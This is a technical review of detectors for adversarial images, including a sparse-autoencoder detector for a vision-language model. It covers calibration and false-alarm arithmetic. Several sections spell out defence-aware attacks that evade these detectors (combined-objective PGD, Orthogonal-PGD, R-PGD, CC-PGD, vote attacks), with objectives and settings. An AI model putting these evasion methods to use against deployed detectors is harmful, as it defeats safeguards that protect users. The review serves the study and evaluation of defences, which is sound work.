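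They tested it on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each was trained separately on CIFAR-10, photographs of 45 kinds of mammal, and six ImageNet classes, giving nine classifiers. The attacks were PGD, CW and AutoAttack, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. PGD and CW ran for 200 steps, and each attack in AutoAttack ran for 100.

Mizrahi and colleagues report only F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged pictures that are attacked, with recall R, another name for the true positive rate:

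F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale of 0 to 100, U-CAN with DNR averaged 90.1 and DNR alone 78.3. But on three of the nine classifiers, DNR did better without U-CAN in every test. With VGG-16 on the ImageNet classes, for example, adding U-CAN lowered the score against AutoAttack at 16/255 from 98.6 to 80.0. A pixel-based detector built much like MagNet averaged 88.9, so using hidden features instead of pixels gained little on this measure.

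The scores also overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Mizrahi and colleagues trained the auxiliary networks without attacks, but they picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of attack, budget, network and dataset. Nobody running a detector can do that, because it requires knowing the attack in advance.

A reader also cannot recover the detection rate at a stated FPR from an F1 score. If clean and attacked images are equal in number, a detector that catches 86% of attacks with an FPR of 5% and one that catches 98% with an FPR of 20% both have an F1 of about 90.

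The defence-aware test used ADA-DKNN, an attack on detectors that compare a picture's features with those of its nearest clean neighbours. The attack ran for 400 steps, pushing the hidden features towards those of clean pictures from the closest wrong class. The average F1 for U-CAN with DNR fell to 70.0. Flagging every picture in a balanced test set would score 66.7, and U-CAN did no better on four of the nine classifiers, where it scored between 66.4 and 66.6.

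Even this result may overstate the combined detector's robustness, because the attacker optimised against a nearest-neighbour detector. Mizrahi and colleagues expected the attack to carry over because DNR also relies on well-separated classes, but an attack on the combined detector's own score could do more damage.

### Recovering one layer from another

Yun and colleagues replace the missing clean picture with a set of small networks that have learned how the layers of a clean picture fit together. Each network takes the features of the last hidden layer, z_L, and tries to recover those of an earlier layer k. The error is:

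e_k(x) = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x))‖₂²

where R_k is the recovery network for layer k. If an attack leaves the early features looking like a cat and the late ones looking like a dog, recovering the early features from the late ones should go badly. The capsule detectors rely on much the same reasoning.

Recovery Testing (RT) combines the errors from n layers into one score:

RT(x) = [log n − H(softmax(e))] · log(mean of e)

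The entropy H measures how evenly the error is spread across layers. When all layers have the same error, H equals log n and the first factor is zero. This factor is largest when one layer has nearly all the error, which is the "few large shifts" pattern. The second factor measures the overall size of the errors.

The size mattered much more than the pattern. Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, removing the size factor lowered the average AUC by 0.100, while removing the pattern factor lowered it by only 0.010. The "few large shifts" in the title describe many attacks well, but the detector relies mostly on ordinary reconstruction error, measured on features instead of pixels.

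RT can't check the step from the last hidden layer to the class scores, because no later layer exists to recover them from. A second score, Logit-layer Testing (LT), covers that step. It uses a handful of image transformations, trained on clean pictures to alter the hidden features while leaving the prediction stable. For each transformation, LT compares two changes:

LT(x) = average of [log(H · Δℓ) − log(Δz)]

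Δℓ is the change in the prediction, Δz is the change in the hidden features, and H is now the entropy of the classifier's original prediction, which is high when the classifier is unsure. A picture scores high if the transformation changes its prediction a lot for a given change in features, as may happen when an attack has barely pushed it over a class boundary.

The full detector, RLT, converts both scores to a standard normal scale based on clean pictures and adds their squares, so an unusually low score is as suspicious as an unusually high one. The recovery networks and transformations train on clean pictures without class labels, and the threshold comes from a separate set of clean pictures.

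For most settings, Yun and colleagues report only AUC against attacks unaware of the defence. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, RLT's AUC was 0.976 against FGSM at ε = 0.05, above 0.999 against PGD at ε = 0.02, and 0.912 against CW. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, a transformer, its AUC was 0.882 against FGSM and 0.845 against PGD, both at ε = 0.03, so a good result on a convolutional network doesn't guarantee one on a transformer.

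The paper reports detection rates for CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 classifier and a budget of 8/255. The table shows percentages of all attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%. The last column is derived from the paper's accuracy figures for the classifier and detector together.

| Defence-unaware attack | Success rate | Flagged | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.3 | 84.8 | 9.2 |
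| PGD | 100 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| CW | 52.8 | 90.5 | 3.9 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 88.9 | 11.1 |

The AutoAttack row conflicts with the AUC of 0.9999 that the same paper reports against AutoAttack on the same classifier. RLT caught only 93.9% of AutoAttack images even at an FPR of 50%, which limits its AUC to at most 0.969. The lower figures are a safer basis for planning around this detector.

Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate allows a rough comparison with the 2020 capsule detector. At an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10, RLT missed about 7% of successful CW attacks, and the capsule detector missed about 6%. Against PGD, RLT missed under 1% and the capsule detector nearly half, although Qin and colleagues measured the capsule detector's figure at the lowest FPR they plotted. The classifiers also differ, and the attacks on the capsule network were targeted. Still, hidden features show no clear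 advantage over pixels against CW.

The claim to detect unseen attacks is stronger for RLT than for U-CAN, because RLT's threshold doesn't depend on attacked pictures either. The choice of starting layers for RT and LT does, because the best layers vary between attacks and finding them requires testing on attacked pictures. But using the same starting layer for both lowered average AUC by only 0.008 to 0.013, so a builder without attacks to test on loses little.

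### When the attacker optimises against the recovery test

Yun and colleagues ran two defence-aware attacks on RLT. The first is PGD on a combined objective. For a perturbation δ within the budget, it minimises:

−L(x + δ, y) + λ · RLT(x + δ)

The first term of the attack's objective rewards a wrong label and the second rewards a low detector score, with λ setting the balance. Parts of RLT block gradients, so the attacker replaces those parts with smooth approximations when computing each step. The attack took 50 steps of size 0.002 from a random start and was tried with λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

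The second attack, Orthogonal-PGD, doesn't need λ. It removes the part of each step that would work against the other goal, so a step towards a wrong label shouldn't raise the detector's score. The paper follows an earlier published protocol for this attack and doesn't list the number of steps.

The undetected rates below, again in per cent, cover only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

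| Defence-aware attack | ℓ∞ budget | Undetected at FPR 5% | Undetected at FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD | 0.01 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 66.3 | 19.2 |
| PGD on the combined objective, λ = 1 | 8/255 | 79.3 | 31.5 |

Ordinary PGD went undetected on 0.7% of images. Adding the detector's score to the attack's objective, with the same budget, number of steps and step size, raised that rate to 79.3%. Rejecting half of all clean images could lower it to 31.5%, but hardly any application could tolerate rejecting so many.

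RLT does make attacks harder. On pictures where ordinary PGD had succeeded, the direction that made the classifier more wrong was nearly always opposed to the direction that lowered the RT score, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). This conflict may explain why attacks failed on so many more pictures at the smaller budget of 0.01, which leaves the attacker less room to satisfy both goals. RLT did better than BEYOND, a 2024 detector that relies on a large external network, at a budget of 8/255 but worse at 0.01. Under Orthogonal-PGD at an FPR of 5%, BEYOND let through 86.2% of pictures at 8/255, compared with 66.3% for RLT, and 11.6% at 0.01, compared with 24.6% for RLT.

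A determined attacker could probably do better than 79.3%. The attack on the combined objective got stronger with each increase in λ, up to the largest value Yun and colleagues tried. They list better optimisation and restarts as future work. These figures are for an ordinary classifier, and pairing RLT with an adversarially trained one changed them a great deal.

They also report that the detector and classifier together withstood SimBA, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, on 97.6% of pictures. This is a useful check that the defence doesn't merely hide gradients. SimBA made 1,000 queries per picture but never queried the detector's score, so the result belongs with those for attacks unaware of the defence.

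### Counting suspicious features in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. An attacker can alter the picture so that the model describes something else. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for such pictures that again uses known attacks, but only a small number of them.

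A sparse autoencoder encodes a layer's features as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero for any one input, and reconstructs the features from that list. In SAEgis the list has 32,768 entries, called sparse features, of which 64 can be active at a time. The researchers trained these autoencoders at several places inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small VLM, using 500,000 pictures and ordinary reconstruction error. They did not use the newer Qwen3-VL because it feeds visual signals into several layers of its language model, which makes the effect of each layer harder to study.

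The obvious next step would be to flag pictures that the autoencoder copies badly. The researchers tried this and found almost no difference in error between clean and attacked pictures. What did differ was which sparse features became active, so they built the detector around those:

1. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model. For each sparse feature, multiply its strongest activation in the picture by log(1 + the number of image patches where it is active).
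2. Average the result over the attacked pictures and subtract the average over the clean ones. Keep the 256 features with the largest difference.
3. For a new picture, count how many of the 256 are active in each patch, and average over the patches.
4. Flag the picture if the average exceeds a threshold, set on 100 more clean pictures for an FPR of 2%.

The strongest version averages the counts from three layers, two in the part of the model that processes images and one in the part that passes its output to the language model. The researchers tested it on general photographs from two collections, NIPS17 and LLaVA-Instruct-150K, and on medical images. The attacks were SSA-CWA, from 2023, and two stronger ones from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, all three designed to transfer from substitute models. The paper gives no perturbation budget for any of them, so the results are hard to compare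 with those for image classifiers.

Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures. The false alarms below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| What changed after feature selection | Attacks caught, of 100 | Clean pictures flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–100 | 0–5 |
| The attack | 90–99 | 0–2 |
| The dataset | 90–100 | 1–22 |

Detection suffered more from a new dataset than from a new attack. SAEgis did worst when its features and threshold were chosen on medical images and it was then tested on general photographs attacked with FOA-Attack. It caught every attack but also flagged 22 clean pictures, 11 times the intended number, because a different kind of clean picture can activate more of the chosen features. A simpler detector, which compares a picture's ordinary hidden features with their averages for clean and attacked pictures, did far worse on new datasets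 and flagged every clean picture in two of the tests.

The sparse features explain less of the results on new attacks. When the researchers chose features using SSA-CWA and tested on the two newer attacks, the simpler detector caught 88% to 100% of attacked pictures once it also combined three layers. SAEgis caught 28% to 58% using only its latest layer and 83% to 98% using only its earliest. The researchers suggest that early layers respond to fine textures that all three attacks disturb. An attack that did not disturb those textures would be a harder test.

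The test on FOA-Attack wasn't entirely blind, either, because the researchers had used FOA-Attack in preliminary experiments to choose the three layers and the number of features. M-Attack isn't a fully independent check, because it activates nearly the same sparse features as FOA-Attack.

The SAEgis paper reports no results against attackers who know about the defence. Its detection rates are therefore the same kind of evidence as RLT's results against ordinary PGD or CW. They don't show how many attacks SAEgis would catch if the attacker also tried to keep those 256 features inactive.

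## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Most of the detectors described above reduce a picture to a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Builders usually choose the threshold without using attacked pictures. They decide on α, the false positive rate (FPR) acceptable for the application, and score a set of clean pictures. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of those scores, so a fraction α of them lie above it. For α = 5% this is the 95th percentile, which Qin and colleagues used in 2019 without tuning it.

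The threshold must be set on clean pictures that were not used in training. A reconstruction network usually copies its training pictures more accurately than new ones, so the training pictures get lower scores. A threshold based on those scores would be too low and would flag more clean pictures in use than the builder intended.

### How far off the threshold can be

Yun and colleagues state the rule exactly. Sort the n clean scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where

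k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 pictures and α = 5%, k is 950. If the next clean picture comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Fifty of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, and any one set can give a threshold that is too high or too low. Yun and colleagues measured the false alarm rate of RLT, their detector, which recovers one layer's features from another's. They trained its networks on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used another 5,000 to put its two scores on a common scale. They then split the 10,000 test pictures at random, setting the threshold on one half and counting false alarms on the other. The detector flagged 279 of 5,000 clean pictures, or 5.58%, with a 95% confidence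 interval of 4.98% to 6.25%.

The interval barely includes the intended 5%, but it accounts only for chance in the half used to count false alarms. The half used to set the threshold adds about the same amount of uncertainty. With both included, the result is about 1.3 standard deviations from 5%, which is unremarkable.

They also repeated the test with smaller calibration sets, drawing 100 sets of each size. The last column below is the theoretical standard deviation, √(α(1 − α)/n). All figures are percentages.

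| Calibration pictures | Mean FPR | 95th percentile of FPR | Standard deviation | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25 | 8.32 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 5.50 | 7.12 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 5.31 | 6.20 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2,500 | 5.51 | 5.76 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The measured spread falls faster than predicted because every sample came from the same 5,000 pictures, so the larger samples overlapped heavily. The predicted column is better for planning.

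Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate (FPR) takes far more data. At α = 0.1%, the rule gives no usable threshold with fewer than 999 clean pictures. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score in the set, and there is a 5% chance that the true FPR is 0.3% or more. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the target FPR takes about 1,900 pictures at a target of 5% and about 100,000 at 0.1%.

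Published detectors sometimes set their thresholds using much less data. SAEgis set its threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate on only 100 clean pictures, which leaves about a 9% chance that the true rate is above 4%, even if the detector is then used on exactly the same kind of pictures.

### Reading an undetected-rate curve

Each threshold gives one FPR and one undetected rate. Qin and colleagues plot the undetected rate against the FPR for a range of thresholds. At the left edge of such a graph, the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, so the undetected rate equals the attack's success rate. Lowering the threshold raises the FPR and reduces the undetected rate until the detector flags everything.

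Readers can use the graph by finding the highest FPR the application can tolerate and reading the height of the curve there. Two curves can cross, so the detector that is better at an FPR of 10% may be worse at 1%.

Yun and colleagues report points on one of these curves for RLT against FGSM, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The figures differ slightly from those in the previous section's table because they come from a different run. The attack was not designed to evade the detector. The undetected rates follow from the paper's accuracy figures. The top row shows the classifier with no detector.

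| FPR (%) | Attacked pictures flagged (%) | Undetected rate (%) | Clean pictures accepted and correctly labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74.3 | 92.5 |
| 1 | 57.7 | 28.6 | 91.8 |
| 5 | 86.8 | 8.5 | 88.5 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 2.7 | 84.6 |
| 20 | 99.0 | 0.6 | 76.1 |

A false positive rate of 5% lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only about four percentage points, because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the flagged pictures anyway.

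Joining the published points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.97 out of 1 for the detection rate against the FPR, but at an FPR of 1% the detector missed 42% of the attacked pictures. These misses barely affect the AUC because FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it, while FPRs above 50% can contribute up to 0.5.

Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading the AUC can be. Detector A catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1% and catches everything from there on, so its AUC is 0.99. Detector B catches 90% of attacks at an FPR near zero, and its detection rate then rises linearly to 100% as the FPR increases, so its AUC is 0.95. At an FPR of 0.1%, A still catches nothing, while B catches about 90% of attacks. A builder who needs a low FPR should therefore look at the detection rate at that FPR and ignore the AUC.

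### Several detectors, one alarm

Some systems run several tests and reject a picture if any test flags it. This catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. If three tests each have an FPR of 5%, the combined rate lies between 5%, when they all flag the same clean pictures, and 15%, when no two tests flag the same one. If the tests are independent, it is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

A builder can keep the combined FPR within a target by dividing the target by the number of tests. With three tests and a 5% target, each test gets an FPR of 1.67%. This is stricter than necessary if the tests often flag the same pictures. Merging the scores and setting one threshold on the result, as RLT does, avoids this.

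Neither remedy works for a test that has no threshold. Of the three tests that Qin and colleagues combined in 2020, only the reconstruction-distance test has an adjustable threshold. Every clean picture that fails the local best or cycle-consistency test is still a false alarm, however high the builder sets that threshold.

This floor can be high. On the capsule network trained without the extra loss term, the cycle-consistency test alone flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so adding a distance test with an FPR of 5% would bring the total to between 33.46% and 38.46%. Qin and colleagues left out the cycle-consistency test when they measured that network. With the extra loss term, the three tests could be set to a combined FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10, so the floor was at most 5%.

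Combining tests can still be worthwhile. On SVHN, the combination missed fewer attacks than any single test at the same total FPR. A fair comparison has to use the total FPR, because if each test is allowed its own 5%, the combination can raise more false alarms than a single test at 5%.

### When attacks are rare

Even with an FPR of 5%, most of a detector's alarms can be false if few of the inputs are attacks. Suppose a system receives a million pictures and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks with an FPR of 5% raises 99 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, which is 5% of the 999,900 clean pictures. Only about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

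In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the FPR, then:

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Cutting the false alarm rate F to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9% of all alarms are real. For half of them to be real, F would have to be about 0.01%, or one clean picture in 10,000. Even defining a threshold that strict takes about 10,000 clean calibration pictures.

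These figures generously assume that D stays at 99% as F falls. In the FGSM results above, lowering the FPR from 5% to 1% cut the detection rate from 86.8% to 57.7%. If D fell to 50% at an FPR of 0.1%, the share of alarms that are real attacks would drop from 9% to under 5%, and half the attacks would go undetected.

Qin and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is. The effect can be calculated from Yun and colleagues' figures by counting a clean picture as handled correctly if the system accepts it and labels it correctly, and an attacked one if the system flags it or labels it correctly. By this measure, running RLT at an FPR of 1% beats having no detector only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% helps only if attacks exceed about 14% of inputs, and raising it from 5% to 10% helps only if they exceed about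 41%.

For a builder who doesn't know how common attacks are, Yun and colleagues suggest multiplying the accuracy on clean pictures by the accuracy on attacked ones and choosing the FPR with the largest product. In the FGSM test this selects 10%. The product is a lower limit on overall accuracy, but a loose one, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two figures and can't fall below the smaller one. The smaller figure is 84.6% at an FPR of 10% and 88.5% at 5%, so a builder worried about the worst case should choose 5%.

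### Odd but innocent pictures

The quantile rule holds only if the clean pictures in use resemble those in the calibration set. If a camera gets dirty, software compresses the images, or users send unexpected pictures, the detector may flag pictures that no one has attacked.

In the Corrupted MNIST experiment that Qin and colleagues ran in 2019, their capsule network mislabelled 4.3% of digits with dotted lines drawn across them, and its detector caught essentially all of those errors. The paper doesn't report how many of the correctly labelled 95.7% the detector also flagged. The undetected rate covers only mislabelled pictures, so a detector that rejected every digit with a dotted line would get the same score as one that rejected only the errors.

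The detector caught almost every error on digits with added noise, dotted lines or zigzags, but missed about 40% of the errors on blurred digits and a third on rotated ones. Added marks increase the distance between a picture and its reconstruction whether or not the classifier gets the label right, so the detector probably also flagged many correctly labelled digits.

Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the detector is used for. An operator looking for attackers will count it as a false alarm, but one who wants to know that a lens is dirty will find it useful.

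To measure these false alarms, Yun and colleagues set RLT's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, then ran RLT on clean pictures that they had altered in harmless ways. They also set a new threshold for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | FPR with the original threshold (%) | FPR with a new threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Brightness | 5.22 | 5.36 |
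| Gaussian blur | 6.46 | 5.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00 | 5.22 |
| Pixelation | 78.78 | 4.88 |

The changes to brightness and contrast were mild, while the noise and pixelation were severe. If 1% of the million pictures in the earlier example were pixelated this severely, those 10,000 pictures alone would produce nearly 7,900 false alarms.

New thresholds brought the FPR back to about 5% in every case, but the paper doesn't report detection rates at those thresholds. A threshold high enough to accept most pixelated pictures probably accepts more attacks too. The operator also has to know that the pictures have changed and collect clean examples of the new kind.

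Noise can raise the false positive rate (FPR) by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. In another test, Yun and colleagues added random noise of up to 32/255 to pictures and kept only those whose predicted label stayed the same. A threshold set for an FPR of 5% flagged 17.5% of them, 3.5 times the intended rate, while one set for 1% flagged 12.4%, over 12 times the intended rate. Noise of up to 8/255 made almost no difference at either threshold.

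Including more kinds of harmless variation in the calibration set reduces false alarms, but it also reduces the share of attacks detected. Yun and colleagues tested this on a related score, which is a research tool rather than a working detector because it compares each altered picture with its clean original. When they calibrated it only on cropped pictures, it flagged 27% of mirrored pictures and 22% of noisy ones. Calibrating on all three kinds brought every false alarm rate to between 4% and 6%, but the share of attacks detected fell from 96% to 88%.

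All of these alterations are artificial. Moving a detector from everyday photographs to medical images is a more realistic change, since products do find new uses. The SAEgis researchers chose features and a threshold on everyday photographs, then tested a single-layer detector on medical images. Their reported precision and recall imply that it flagged 41 of 100 clean images when they chose the features using SSA-CWA. Combining three layers reduced this to 13.

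With features chosen using M-Attack, the same move had the opposite effect. The single-layer detector flagged only one in 100 clean medical images but missed 34 of the 100 attacked ones. Few false alarms on new data therefore do not prove that the threshold still works.

Operators can detect part of this problem without labelling any inputs. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of inputs the detector flags is close to its FPR. If that share climbs from 5% to 15% over a week, either the pictures have changed or an attack is under way, and someone should look at a sample.

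### What happens to a rejected picture

The simplest way to handle a rejected picture is to send it to a person. The reviewer only has to identify what it shows, not whether an attacker has altered it, and a small perturbation rarely makes that harder. A person can read a house number in seconds without training, but reading a medical scan takes a specialist.

In the base-rate calculation, an FPR of 5% gives roughly 50,000 alarms, which would take about 417 hours to review at 30 seconds each. An FPR of 0.1% gives 1,100 alarms, which would take about nine hours. At the 5% rate, reviewers would also see some 500 harmless images for every attack, and they may start approving the classifier's label without looking, which would let through attacks the detector had flagged.

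Weighing the harm from missed attacks against the harm from needless rejections is a more practical way to choose a threshold than comparing accuracy. With 100 attacks among a million inputs, moving RLT from an FPR of 1% to 5% would reject about 40,000 more clean pictures and stop about 20 more FGSM attacks. That is worth doing only if a missed attack does at least 2,000 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which might be true for a system that unlocks doors but almost certainly isn't for a photo album.

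Where no reviewer is available, the system can ask for another picture. This delays an honest user by a few seconds, but it also gives an attacker another try. At an undetected rate of 8.5%, an attacker who submits ten different altered pictures has about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. The system therefore needs a limit on retries, and its builder should judge the detector by the chance that an attacker succeeds within that limit.

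## Testing reconstruction detectors against attackers who know about them

A defence-aware attack on a reconstruction detector must make the classifier give a wrong label, and the image reconstructed from that label must match the input closely enough to pass. Combining these goals is difficult, and an attack that does it poorly makes a weak detector look strong.

### The reconstructive attack

The attack that Qin and colleagues built in 2019, R-PGD, updates the perturbation δ twice in every round. For an untargeted attack on a picture x with true label y, the updates are:

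1. δ ← clip_ε(δ + c · β · sign(∇_δ ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y)))
2. δ ← clip_ε(δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇_δ ‖r(v_f(x+δ)) − (x + δ)‖₂))

The first update raises the classification error, ℓ_net. The second lowers the distance between the altered image and its reconstruction from the class the network now predicts. The clip function keeps δ within the budget, and the step size c was 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

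The parameter β sets how much of each round goes to fooling the classifier and how much to making the image easier to reconstruct. At β = 1 the attack is ordinary PGD, and at β = 0 it only makes the image easier to reconstruct. At β = 0.5, each of the two updates changes every pixel value by 0.005, so a value moves by 0.01 in the round if both updates move it in the same direction and returns to where it started if they move it in opposite directions.

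If β is too high, the detector catches most of the mislabelled pictures, and if it is too low, few pictures get a wrong label. Nobody can know the best value in advance, so Qin and colleagues tuned β for each model and dataset and reported the highest undetected rate they found. They ran the attack for 1,000 rounds on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN.

The table gives their untargeted results as success rate/undetected rate, in per cent, at an FPR of 5%. The budgets are the same as in their defence-unaware tests.

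| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 88.1/37.9 | 84.9/75.5 | 98.9/97.5 |
| CNN+CR | 99.4/87.7 | 91.5/86.0 | 99.9/99.5 |
| CNN+R | 95.1/70.5 | 98.9/90.0 | 100.0/99.9 |

When attacks are designed to evade the detector, about 99% of those that fool the capsule network on SVHN also pass its detector. On MNIST, the capsule network's detector still stops more than half of such attacks. CNN+CR lets through no ordinary PGD attacks on MNIST, but it lets through 87.7% of the attacks designed to evade detection.

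Qin and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack evades the detector "with much smaller success rate". That holds on MNIST, where the success rate against the capsule network fell from 99% to 88.1% for untargeted attacks and from 86% to 50.7% for targeted ones. On the other two datasets, it fell by at most about two percentage points.

They also conclude that class conditioning makes ordinary convolutional networks more robust. The evidence is mixed, and part of it depends on an apparent misprint. For targeted attacks on CNN+CR with Fashion-MNIST, the main text gives 89.8/84.4 (the second number is the undetected rate), while the appendix gives 78.1/72.0. The main text's pair also appears in the appendix as the result of an untargeted attack, so it is probably a copying error. If the appendix is right, conditioning lowered the undetected rate from 88.4% to 72.0%. In the untargeted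 MNIST test, however, it raised the rate from 70.5% to 87.7%.

### Attacking three tests at once

To get past the 2020 capsule detector, an attacker has to pass all three of its tests. Qin and colleagues wrote an attack for this purpose, CC-PGD. It keeps the two-stage structure but replaces the reconstruction distance in the second stage with:

ℓ_r = α₁ · ‖r(v_f(x′)) − x′‖₂ − α₂ · (average of ‖r(v_k) − x′‖₂ over the other classes k) + α₃ · ℓ_net(f(r(v_f(x′))), f(x′))

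The α₁ term targets the global threshold test. The α₂ term targets the local best test by pushing the other classes' copies away from the picture. The α₃ term targets the cycle-consistency test by making the classifier give the copy and the picture the same label.

The attack worked best with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 20, so the final version does not directly optimize for passing the local best test. Qin and colleagues suggest that the first two terms conflict because all the copies share the same background capsules. Another reason may be that the α₂ term averages over all the rivals, while the test compares the predicted class's copy only with its closest rival. The attack can therefore improve the term by pushing away copies that were already far off.

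They used 200 rounds, random targets, and the same budgets as before, 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN the success rate fell substantially, from 96.0% under ordinary PGD to 69.0% under CC-PGD. They show the SVHN undetected rates only as a curve. On CIFAR-10 the success rate fell only slightly, from 49.3% to 46.8%, and 28.9% of attacked pictures were both mislabelled and undetected at an FPR of 5%.

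Qin and colleagues compare this 28.9% with 97.8% and 98.4% for two other detectors under defence-aware attacks. Much of the gap arises because attacks fooled the classifiers behind the other two detectors nearly every time, but fooled the capsule network less than half the time. About 62% of the attacks that fooled the capsule network also got past all three tests.

There are two reasons to think a better attack would raise the 28.9%. First, every attack in the paper was targeted, and untargeted attacks are easier. Second, the CW attack succeeded only 78.0% of the time on CIFAR-10. CW has no fixed budget, so it can in principle always turn a picture into a real example of the target class, and its failures were therefore failures of its search. The network may be hard to attack with CW without being robust.

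In the paper's favour, Qin and colleagues checked that PGD and CC-PGD reached 100% success once the budget exceeded 50/255, and that the success rate had almost levelled off by 200 rounds.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

Both capsule papers argue that the undetected rate overstates the problem. To pass the detector, an attacker has to make the image easy to reconstruct as the wrong class, and the simplest way may be to make it look like that class. If an attack changes a 3 so that people also read it as an 8, then 8 is a correct classification. Qin and colleagues call such an attack "deflected".

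In 2018, Frosst and colleagues attacked SVHN pictures with 0 as the target class, and several of the results looked like zeros. But their attack's budget grew with the number of steps, and the pictures they show come from 100 steps of 0.01. That is enough to turn a black pixel white, so the attack could draw a zero. The budget doesn't fully explain the resemblance, because with the same number of steps on Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network came to look like trousers, the target class, but attacks on the two convolutional networks did not.

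The 2019 paper used a smaller budget, 25/255, and showed a random sample of successful, undetected attacks on SVHN. Qin and colleagues judged by eye that "many" of those against the capsule network resembled the target class, but gave no count. They also measured how often targeted attacks succeeded for each pair of Fashion-MNIST classes. Success depended heavily on how alike the two classes looked for the capsule network, but not for the convolutional networks. The capsule network's result is what one would expect if an attack had to change the picture's content.

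In 2020, Qin and colleagues asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the digit in SVHN pictures. The pictures were a mixture of clean ones, undetected attacks on the capsule network and successful attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255. Five people labelled each of 1,500 pictures.

People gave the attacker's target label to 69.7% of the undetected transfer attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% of the successful transfer attacks on the convolutional network. The budget was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. The study is good evidence that deflection happens.

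It is a weaker excuse than the 69.7% figure suggests. That figure applies to attacks computed on a substitute model. Qin and colleagues report that fewer of the white-box attacks were deflected, but they give that share only in a chart. Transfer attacks are a favourable sample because a picture that has really become an 8 is likely to fool any network, including one the attacker has never seen. It is also unclear what the 69.7% is a share of. The description of the method refers to "uniformly labeled images", which may leave out pictures on which the five people disagreed, while the conclusion gives the figure as 70% of all the undetected transfer attacks.

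There was no such study on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues show one chosen example per class, at a budget of 25/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and acknowledge that attacks on this dataset "do not reliably resemble the target class". There is therefore no reason to discount the 28.9% undetected rate on CIFAR-10.

Even on SVHN, at least three in ten undetected attacks are still ordinary adversarial examples. A comparison with adversarial training would also have to treat both defences alike. If an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can really change a digit, then some of an adversarially trained classifier's errors at that budget are equally excusable, and the tester should exclude them too.

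Deflection also matters less when nobody looks at the images. It prevents an attacker from fooling the system without a person noticing, but an attacker who wants an unmonitored system to read an 8 can still make it do so.

### Attacking the votes

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) questioned whether attackers had been getting useful gradients from capsule networks.

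In a capsule network, each lower-level capsule produces a vector for every class, called a vote, that estimates the class's output capsule. Routing then sets the weight of each vote by repeatedly adding up the votes, comparing each one with the total, and giving more weight to those that point in the same direction as the total.

An ordinary attack follows the gradient back through all the rounds of routing. Gu and colleagues skipped them. They took the plain average of the N votes, applied the network's squashing function g, which scales a vector's length (the class's score) to between 0 and 1, and ran PGD on the result:

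maximise ℓ_net(log g((1/N) · Σᵢ voteᵢ(x + δ)), y)

They then gave the altered picture to the complete network, including its routing. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, this cut the capsule network's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 4.83%. The successful perturbations were almost the same size under both attacks, with an average ℓ2 norm of about 1.1, so larger changes don't explain the lower accuracy under the vote attack.

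Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs, which would mean that much of the network's apparent robustness came from a failure of the attack. They did not isolate routing as the cause, but the large drop in accuracy at an unchanged budget shows that the earlier attack missed adversarial examples.

The exact loss formula mattered a great deal. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses, instead of averaging the votes first, left robust accuracy at 43.31%. This attack was much weaker than one that ignored the votes altogether, because a few votes with very large losses dominated the gradient. A tester who tried only this version might have concluded that attacking the votes doesn't work.

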